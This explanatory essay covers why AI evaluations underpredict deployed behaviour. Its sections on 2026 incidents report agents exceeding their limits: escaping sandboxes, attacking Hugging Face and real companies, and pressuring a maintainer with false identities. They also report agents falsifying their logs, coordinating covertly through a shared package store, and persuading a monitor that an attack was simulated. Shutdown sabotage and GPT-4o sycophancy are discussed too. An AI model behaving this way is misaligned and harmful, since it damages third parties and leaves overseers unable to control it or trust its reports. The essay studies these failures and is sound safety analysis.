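A system may perform differently in use than it did in tests, even if it hasn't changed since. One reason for this evaluation gap is that a test may not measure what the assessor cares about. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer in a warmer tone. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, but their error rates on other tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad.

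If the original model made errors in 20% of cases, its warm version would make them in 30% to 50%. A company that made its product friendlier and then repeated only the standard benchmarks would not notice the increase. Those benchmarks consist mostly of neutral questions, but people who ask an assistant about their health often mention what they fear or already believe.

The name of a test can also be misleading. Gupta and colleagues compare two benchmarks for "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. One consists entirely of tasks on a Linux computer and the other mainly of questions. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so an assessor who reads only that a model "has low situational awareness" has learned little.

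Sometimes several explanations fit the same result. One group of researchers reported that models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow the shutdown. A later investigation attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish the task, though some commentators might take it as evidence of a drive for self-preservation. An assessor needs to know which explanation is right, because a developer can fix an ambiguous instruction by rewording it, but a drive for self-preservation would probably show up in other situations too.

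### Abilities that testers do not draw out

A capability is what a system can do when people set it up and prompt it well, so a low score may only mean that the testers set it up or prompted it badly. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around the model. If a safety rule had applied to models that score above 80%, the choice of software would have determined whether the rule applied to GPT-6 Astra.

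A score of this kind is best understood as a minimum. Testers may have only days or weeks with a model, while customers, who far outnumber them, can experiment for months. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If one in a million of them gets more out of a model than its testers did, that is at least 700 people.

Developers can narrow the gap by giving testers more time, better software and a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. They can also take the remaining doubt into account when they decide on safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This was a sensible response to an inconclusive result, since the tests had not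 shown that the models could give such help either.

### Tests that a model recognises

A propensity is what a system tends to do when it is free to choose among actions. It is harder to test than a capability because the test itself may influence the choice, much as a restaurant may clean up before an announced inspection. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

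Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The three very different time horizons that METR gave for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much such loopholes can affect a result.

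A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it, so awareness alone does not invalidate a result. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in use. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, then

rate in use = rate in tests / (1 − a)

The rate in use is 1.02 times the rate in the tests when *a* is 2%, and 1.26 times when *a* is 20.6%. Even the larger correction is small compared with the threefold difference that Gupta and colleagues produced by changing the judge.

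This calculation is reassuring only if the model is equally likely to recognise every test. Tests for the worst misconduct may be the easiest to recognise, because nobody can stage a real catastrophe and the scenarios are often contrived. If a model recognised 95% of those tests, its rate of serious misconduct in use could be 20 times the rate in the tests. Researchers may also underestimate *a* if they rely on a model's written reasoning, since the model could recognise a test without mentioning it there.

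A model's behaviour can depend on context even when it has not recognised that it is being tested. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models whose training included misaligned examples along with common measures to prevent or repair the damage. The models showed little or no misalignment on the standard questions but still misbehaved in some other contexts, in certain experiments in more than a fifth of their answers. The measures often lowered the rate in those contexts too, but the standard questions made them look more effective than they were.

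The same paper corrects the result of a control experiment described earlier. In the original study, models trained to write insecure code for teaching purposes had seemed unaffected. When the researchers tested GPT-4.1 in a wider range of contexts, they found significant misalignment after this training too. The original team had tested for misalignment, but not in the contexts where it occurred.

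### Faulty questions and unreliable scoring

Errors in a test can distort its results in either direction. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair real software problems, and automatic checks test whether each repair works. AI companies long competed for the best score on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

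That is about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, so a perfect programmer might score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, so the models could have reproduced solutions from memory. Faulty checks lower scores and leaked problems raise them, but the two errors do not reliably cancel out. A model that has memorised a published solution may pass a check that rejects other correct answers, so a gain of three points near the top of the scale could reflect better memory rather than better programming.

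Safety benchmarks have similar faults. DeceptionBench's developers reported that its scores agreed with human judgement 97.1% of the time, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the information needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. They also cite a review of AI benchmarks that included nine on safety. Four of the nine did not define what they were supposed to measure, and eight had no human results for comparison.

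Many safety tests also use an AI model as a judge to score the answers, because people cannot read them all. Small differences in the judge's instructions can change its scores. Gupta and colleagues point out that several studies of emergent misalignment told the judge that an answer might be harmful, which could make it more likely to find harm. Using several judges and checking a sample by hand both help, though neither would have supplied the information missing in DeceptionBench.

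### Which conclusions survive

A defender of testing can reply that an assessor often needs to know only which of two models is more dangerous, and that an imperfect test can be enough to tell. Good evidence for this comes from Domingues and colleagues, who compared their large benchmark with the eight questions from the original research on emergent misalignment. The two tests ranked eight models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.88.

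The short test was less useful for identifying what was wrong with a model. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. After training on the insecure-code data, these models had a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but discrimination rose by an average of 0.18 on the larger benchmark. That increase would matter a great deal to a bank that wants a model to screen loan applications, and the short test would not have detected it.

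Rankings are also unreliable if the models differ in how easily they recognise tests, or if testers set up some models better than others. A ranking is usually trustworthy when the test conditions are the same and the scores are far apart, but faulty questions alone could explain a gap of a few points.

Tests provide the strongest evidence when they find a hazard. If a model breaks into a well-defended test server, and the testers have checked that it did not exploit a flaw in the scoring, then it can do so, regardless of evaluation awareness or poor prompting. Eight questions were enough to reveal emergent misalignment, though too few to measure it well. When tests find no hazard, they show only that these testers did not find the behaviour with this set-up. Even a long series of tests without a failure only limits how high the failure rate can be.

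In the earlier hacking benchmark example, the new model solved 60% of the tasks and its predecessor solved 40%. If the testers used the same software and effort for both, the assessor can reasonably treat the new model as the greater hazard. It is still unclear how much greater the risk is, and Touzet and colleagues call for research into how well laboratory results predict real-world risk. A developer could contribute by releasing a model to a limited group first, recording how often it fails or helps with an attack, and comparing those figures with what the tests suggested.

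## What does autonomous action add to the uncertainty?

A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. If a hospital's chatbot drafts a message that cancels the wrong appointment, a receptionist can correct it before it is sent. An AI agent with access to the calendar cancels the appointment itself, offers the slot to another patient and writes to both of them. By the time the receptionist notices, the agent has already taken several actions that depend on the mistaken cancellation.

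An autonomous agent needs accounts to act, and an account often permits more than the task requires. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a research agent that is allowed to inspect a project's code but not to contact its maintainer. An ordinary internet connection lets the agent do both. An assessor therefore has to consider everything the agent can reach through its accounts, as well as what its user asked for.

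People also have less time to intervene. If a person approves every step, the agent saves little work, so people tend to check the result or read the logs afterwards. Long runs are hard to test for the same reason. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, it reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only in later use inside the company.

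### Errors in a long chain

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a task takes 100 steps, and a single error ruins it. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 37% chance of success (0.99^100). An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. If each agent were tested on only 50 steps, neither would probably make an error, so a short test can miss the difference between an agent that usually fails the full task and one that usually succeeds.

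Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors. If an agent repairs a share *c* of them, then

chance of success = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

where *e* is the error rate per step and *n* the number of steps. With an error rate of 1% and nine in ten errors repaired, the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This only works for errors that the agent can undo. It can restore a calendar entry, but it can't make a patient forget a message.

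Errors are also rarely independent. Suppose an agent doing 100-step tasks misunderstands one task in a hundred, gets every step of it wrong, and makes no other errors. It gets 99% of steps right and completes 99% of its tasks, whereas it would complete only 37% if errors at the same rate were independent. But a second copy of the agent may misunderstand the same task, in which case comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

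METR's time horizons suggest that the simple formula does not describe real agents well. With a constant error rate, an agent's 50% horizon should be about three times its 80% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it was nearly eleven times. If the number of steps is roughly proportional to task length, the success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than the formula predicts. Recovery from errors and correlation between them could both contribute.

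Long runs also give a rare harmful action more opportunities to occur. If its chance is 1 in 100,000 per step, it has about a 2% chance of appearing in 2,000 steps of testing, but would occur about ten times in a million steps of use. The chance may also change during a run, because an agent that has run out of permitted ways to finish its task may try ones that are not permitted. The persistence that helps it recover from errors makes this more likely.

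### Agents that affect one another

The calculation changes again if agents can exchange information. Suppose each of 1,000 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a loophole in a test. On average, one agent finds it, and there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If the agents can communicate, a single discovery lets all of them use the loophole. The average number of agents with the loophole then rises from 1 to about 630, although no agent has become more capable.

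A similar incident happened at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet and from the company's other systems. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous activity. The agents could install software from an internal store of packages, so they did not need to contact outside servers.

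Agents in different sandboxes then began to leave one another messages in this store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, or nine to ten a minute. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments to others.

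About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package software. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many of these agents had tasks that, by mistake, had no solution. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents worked out within hours what the answers had to be, but they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face for answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The check they were trying to get around did not exist, so the attack gained them nothing.

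OpenAI had assumed that agents in separate sandboxes could not affect one another, but it gave them a shared store whose design did not separate users' activity. Assessing the agents one at a time would have missed much of the danger, because the group did things that no member could have done alone. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others.

There had been warnings since May, when agents in training runs left notes in the store. By 26 May, some of the agents had reached the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on duty advised that the run did not have to stop. After the store broke down on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The new message board appeared a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*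 (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face only on 20 July, a week after the attack there had ended. It had also trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board existed, so the model may have learned to look for message boards. If so, the earlier lapse was a cause of the later incident as well as a warning of it.

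The investigation was limited because its data did not include all the activity and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. This is a problem for any assessment that relies on an agent's own log. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents on the message board but a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

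### Other incidents in 2026

In October, three American agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices in which they call such an event a "control incident". According to Eurasia Review, the term covers cases where a highly capable agent takes significant actions that breach the limits of its task or of human oversight, when neither its operator nor an attacker told it to.

Anthropic has examined four incidents of this kind, in which its models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but this assumption was wrong because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic expected the models to attack fictional targets. Instead, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its target's, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems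 installed. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits, so the models broke no explicit rule about targets.

Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI have also disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

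These disclosures show that the problem affects more than one company, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs because companies find more incidents when they search harder. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. The company later scanned 481 million and found no others as severe.

### What 10 runs in 122 can show

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. The report covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models tried to obtain a protected piece of data from simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It did not expect agents to use the connection to target real people, and admits that it was too slow to revisit this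 judgement as models became more capable.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Ten runs in 122 is 8%. If the runs were independent and equally likely to go wrong, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14%. Results differed greatly between models.

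| Model | Runs | With unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5 to 14% |

The 8% figure therefore depends on how often AISI happened to run each model. With Mythos 5 alone, it would have been 21%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If the 122 runs contain only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval for all models widens to 3–21%.

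Even the wider interval covers only chance variation, not the evaluation gap. AISI had chosen difficult hacking tasks, and errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think these errors fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. Customers also use these models with safeguards on, and Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely.

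Anthropic's first scan shows how much the choice of runs affects the result. It found six harmful runs among the 141,000 transcripts, or 0.004%, nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's figure. This is not a rate for ordinary use either, because the transcripts came from cybersecurity tests and Anthropic had selected those in which it believed the model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic does not say how many runs actually had access.

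To estimate how often agents take unsanctioned actions in ordinary use, an assessor would need to know how often users' tasks resemble AISI's and how often safeguards fail. If one task in 10,000 resembled AISI's and safeguards stopped nine in ten unsanctioned actions, the rate would be about eight in ten million tasks, or eight a day if people gave agents ten million tasks daily. The one-in-10,000 and nine-in-ten figures are invented, and AISI's test cannot provide real ones.

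### Faulty containment or a tendency of the models?

In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real systems by mistake. If so, the remedy is mainly better sandboxes. In Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot. A reader suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior".

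This kind of persistence is itself a tendency, even if the agent has no aim beyond its task. If containment fully explained it, different models should behave similarly in the same situation, and a model should stop once it has good evidence that its target is real. Researchers have since tested both predictions.

Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the AISI incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% is much higher than the 21% in AISI's test because most of AISI's runs never reached such a point.

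In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack, added up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 additions, the model attacked every time, although, when asked, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

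These results are strong evidence that Mythos 5 tended to carry on regardless. Anthropic has therefore changed its view and now attributes its incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants.

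It is less clear how far other models share the tendency. In AISI's replays, six of the seven models, including GPT-5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. But in a separate simulated test by AISI, GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The replays started just before an attack and measured whether the model continued, while the other test measured complete attacks. An assessor could therefore call GPT-5.5 safe or unsafe depending on which result was available.

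Both experiments are also weakened by the possibility that a model recognises the simulation. It may then attack because it expects no real harm, or refrain because it thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for the first reason, and think the second may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. In Anthropic's replays of the incident with the malicious package, Mythos 5 did stop when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

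On the present evidence, both the containment and the models' behaviour were at fault. AISI (2026) argues in its October findings that test environments have to prevent harm however a model behaves, and that the model's alignment also failed. The two faults are not independent. At OpenAI, the agents' persistence helped break the containment, so multiplying the chance of a faulty sandbox by the chance of a reckless model would underestimate the risk.

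Monitoring can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent starts a harmful action in one run in 100 and a monitor misses one such action in 100. If the failures are independent, harm goes unnoticed in one run in 10,000. If the monitor reads the agent's reasoning and accepts its justification for the action half the time, the figure rises to one in 200. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions while the agent is running caught the behaviour reliably.

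To find out how much each fault contributes, researchers could run the same models on solvable tasks with explicit limits. AISI tried setting explicit limits with GPT-6 Astra. Even when the instructions said that only listed local systems were in scope, the model occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated outside targets. Records from ordinary use would show whether this happens outside tests.

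Researchers also need to know where the tendency comes from. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause, but additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning in its tests. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

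Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real. Anthropic has since added one, but a test modelled on a past incident may not reveal the next kind of misalignment. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents.

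## Why does it matter that one model is used in so many settings?

AISI's test consisted of 122 runs. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). It passed one billion only in August, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports. Other companies also build OpenAI's models into their own software, and earlier in 2026 OpenAI counted more than 15 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute from this use.

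A model that is used in many settings is used so often that failures too rare to appear in tests happen regularly. It also runs in conditions that nobody tested. More tests of the same kind help find the rare failures, but they do little to cover the untested conditions.

### What a clean test result leaves open

Suppose a developer tests a model in 10,000 conversations and finds no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.03%. The general form of this calculation is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure.

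If each of ChatGPT's users has one conversation a week, a rate of 0.03% means 360,000 failures a week. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. To bound the expected number at one a week, the developer would need 3.6 billion tests without a failure, as many conversations as all the users have in three weeks. If the true rate were at that bound, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one failure in any given week.

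Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure. A developer can tolerate 360,000 clumsy apologies a week, but a single set of working instructions for a nerve agent could be a disaster, so the worst failures need the most testing.

The rule also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones and that the scoring catches every failure. If it catches only half, the upper bound doubles to 720,000 a week. If the test conversations differ from real ones, the bound does not apply, because a model's answers to ten thousand questions about gardening, for example, are no evidence of how it answers somebody in a mental health crisis.

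OpenAI has tried to make its tests more representative by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, removed the old model's last answer from each conversation and had the new model write a replacement. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates in real use.

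In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues predicted how often models would show particular behaviours after release. Across several releases, their predictions were wrong by a median factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. For the changes a developer most needs to know about, those by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

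Models are also less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the conventional tests. But the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 1.2 billion messages a week, a failure at that rate would happen 6,000 times.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

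An ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful answer. A model that refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 will nearly always pass an ordinary test, but its 0.1% failure rate is a warning that a slightly different request might get a harmful answer more often.

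Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If *p* is the failure probability of the worst query among *n*, the theory suggests that

−log(−log p) = A + B log n

where *A* and *B* are constants that they estimate from the test. In practice this means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of *p* by the same factor.

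Suppose the worst query in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −3 and −2, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by two-thirds. The worst query in 10,000 would then fail about 4.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. A developer who saw no harmful answers in 1,000 tests could still expect 100,000 users to find a request that gets a harmful answer about one time in eight.

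The researchers tested this method on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test results, underestimated it 72% of the time.

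A forecast that is off by up to tenfold is still more useful than knowing only that nothing went wrong in the test. However, the forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. The researchers tested them on increases of up to about a thousandfold in the number of queries, but going from 10,000 tests to 1.2 billion conversations is a 120,000-fold increase. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their requests when the old ones fail.

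Estimating a small probability takes many attempts, even for one query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models 10,000 times per model. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests on a single attempt, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B also complied with 1.6% on a single attempt but reached only 64% over 10,000, a difference that did not show up in the single-attempt rates.

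Angell and colleagues reduce the number of attempts needed by altering the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 attempts. But they found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will give harmful answers when millions of people word their own requests.

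Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that representative tests become imprecise when failures are rare. Red-teaming, in which testers search for the worst failures, finds extreme cases but doesn't show how likely they are. The researchers estimated how often models produce absurdly long or repetitive answers. Their estimates varied substantially with the mix of prompts, and they warn against treating them as rates in real use.

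### One model in three workplaces

People give a model many kinds of prompts, and the mix keeps changing. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations. The remainder is still hundreds of millions of conversations a week. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 concerns a specialised task such as calculating a drug dose for a premature baby. There would be 12,000 such conversations a week, but a random sample of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time, so last year's sample also becomes less representative of current use.

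The same mistake can be trivial in one workplace and ruinous in another. An assessor can estimate the cost in each with

expected cost = tasks × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches × cost of an uncaught error

Suppose an insurance office, a patient advice line and a software company each give the same model 10,000 tasks a month, and it makes a mistake in 1% of them. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

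| Setting | What the model can do | Check on its work | Uncaught errors | Cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Write text | A clerk reads and signs each letter | 10 of 100 | $20 | $200 |
| Advising patients | Write text | The patient, who often cannot judge the advice | 80 of 100 | $1,000 | $80,000 |
| Operating a company's systems | Change and delete data | Automatic checks before each change | 5 of 100 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

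The software company has the best checks, but its expected cost is 1,250 times the insurance office's because an error that gets past those checks can destroy data. If the company withdraws the model's permission to delete anything, the average cost of an uncaught error might fall to $2,000. The monthly cost would then be $10,000, well below that of the advice line.

In reality, the error rate would also differ between settings because of the evaluation gap. Patients using the advice line may leave out an important symptom, so a model can do well on written medical cases and still advise people badly. A trial discussed in the next section examined this difference. The harm also varies widely around the $1,000 average, since most wrong advice does no harm but a little of it delays treatment for a heart attack.

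AI agents in consumer products are also getting more permissions. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can sign in to a user's accounts on websites and pay for purchases, but that the user confirms every payment. That check limits mistaken purchases, but it would not stop an agent from making a mistaken change to an account that involves no payment.

Companies can test an agent in the setting where they will use it, but seldom completely. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes and has revealed mistakes in how the agents use tools. But in these simulations, any tool that could change a customer's data returns a made-up reply, so the effects on live systems, which could cost a customer money, remain untested. Nubank therefore also evaluates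 its agents in live use.

Neither the developer nor the customer can work out the risk alone, because the developer knows most about the model, while the customer knows what the model can do in the company's systems and who checks its work. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of companies may not know which of them let it delete data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests can also miss a common failure if nobody measures it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which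 had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. The company gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' impressions and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

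Over the weekend it became clear that the model was also validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and finished about 24 hours later.

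This problem differed from the rare failures that the rule of three describes. Ten times as many tests would probably have produced the same good scores, and a larger user trial would have collected more approval. The warm-toned models described earlier also did well on standard benchmarks while making more errors elsewhere. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

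The variety of uses made ChatGPT's excessive agreement more dangerous. It does little harm when somebody wants a birthday poem, but it can endanger a person who wants encouragement to stop eating. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI wrote that no single default personality could suit them all. The company had also underestimated how many people were asking for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

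OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would let testers' concerns block a release even when the measurements look good. Both accounts come from the company, and neither gives figures for how much the model's behaviour changed or how many people it harmed. They are still good evidence about the tests, since a company has little reason to invent warnings it overruled.

### When everybody depends on the same model

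The update changed ChatGPT for all its users within two days. When many people share one model, failures can happen together, which changes the risk even if the average number of failures stays the same.

Suppose each of 100 hospitals uses an AI agent to schedule operations, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent fails each day, and nearby hospitals can take the urgent patients. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all the hospitals use the same model and every failure affects all of them at once, the average is still one a day, but on one day in a hundred all the agents fail and no hospital can help another. Kaplan and Garrick's damage curve would show this difference.

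Real failures lie somewhere between these extremes. If *N* forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then averaging their forecasts is only as useful as averaging those of

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured correlations of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent working alone, at 70.2%. A company that has ten copies of a model check one another's work therefore gets little more than one opinion.

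Buying models from several developers may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Overlapping training data and similar training methods may explain the correlation.

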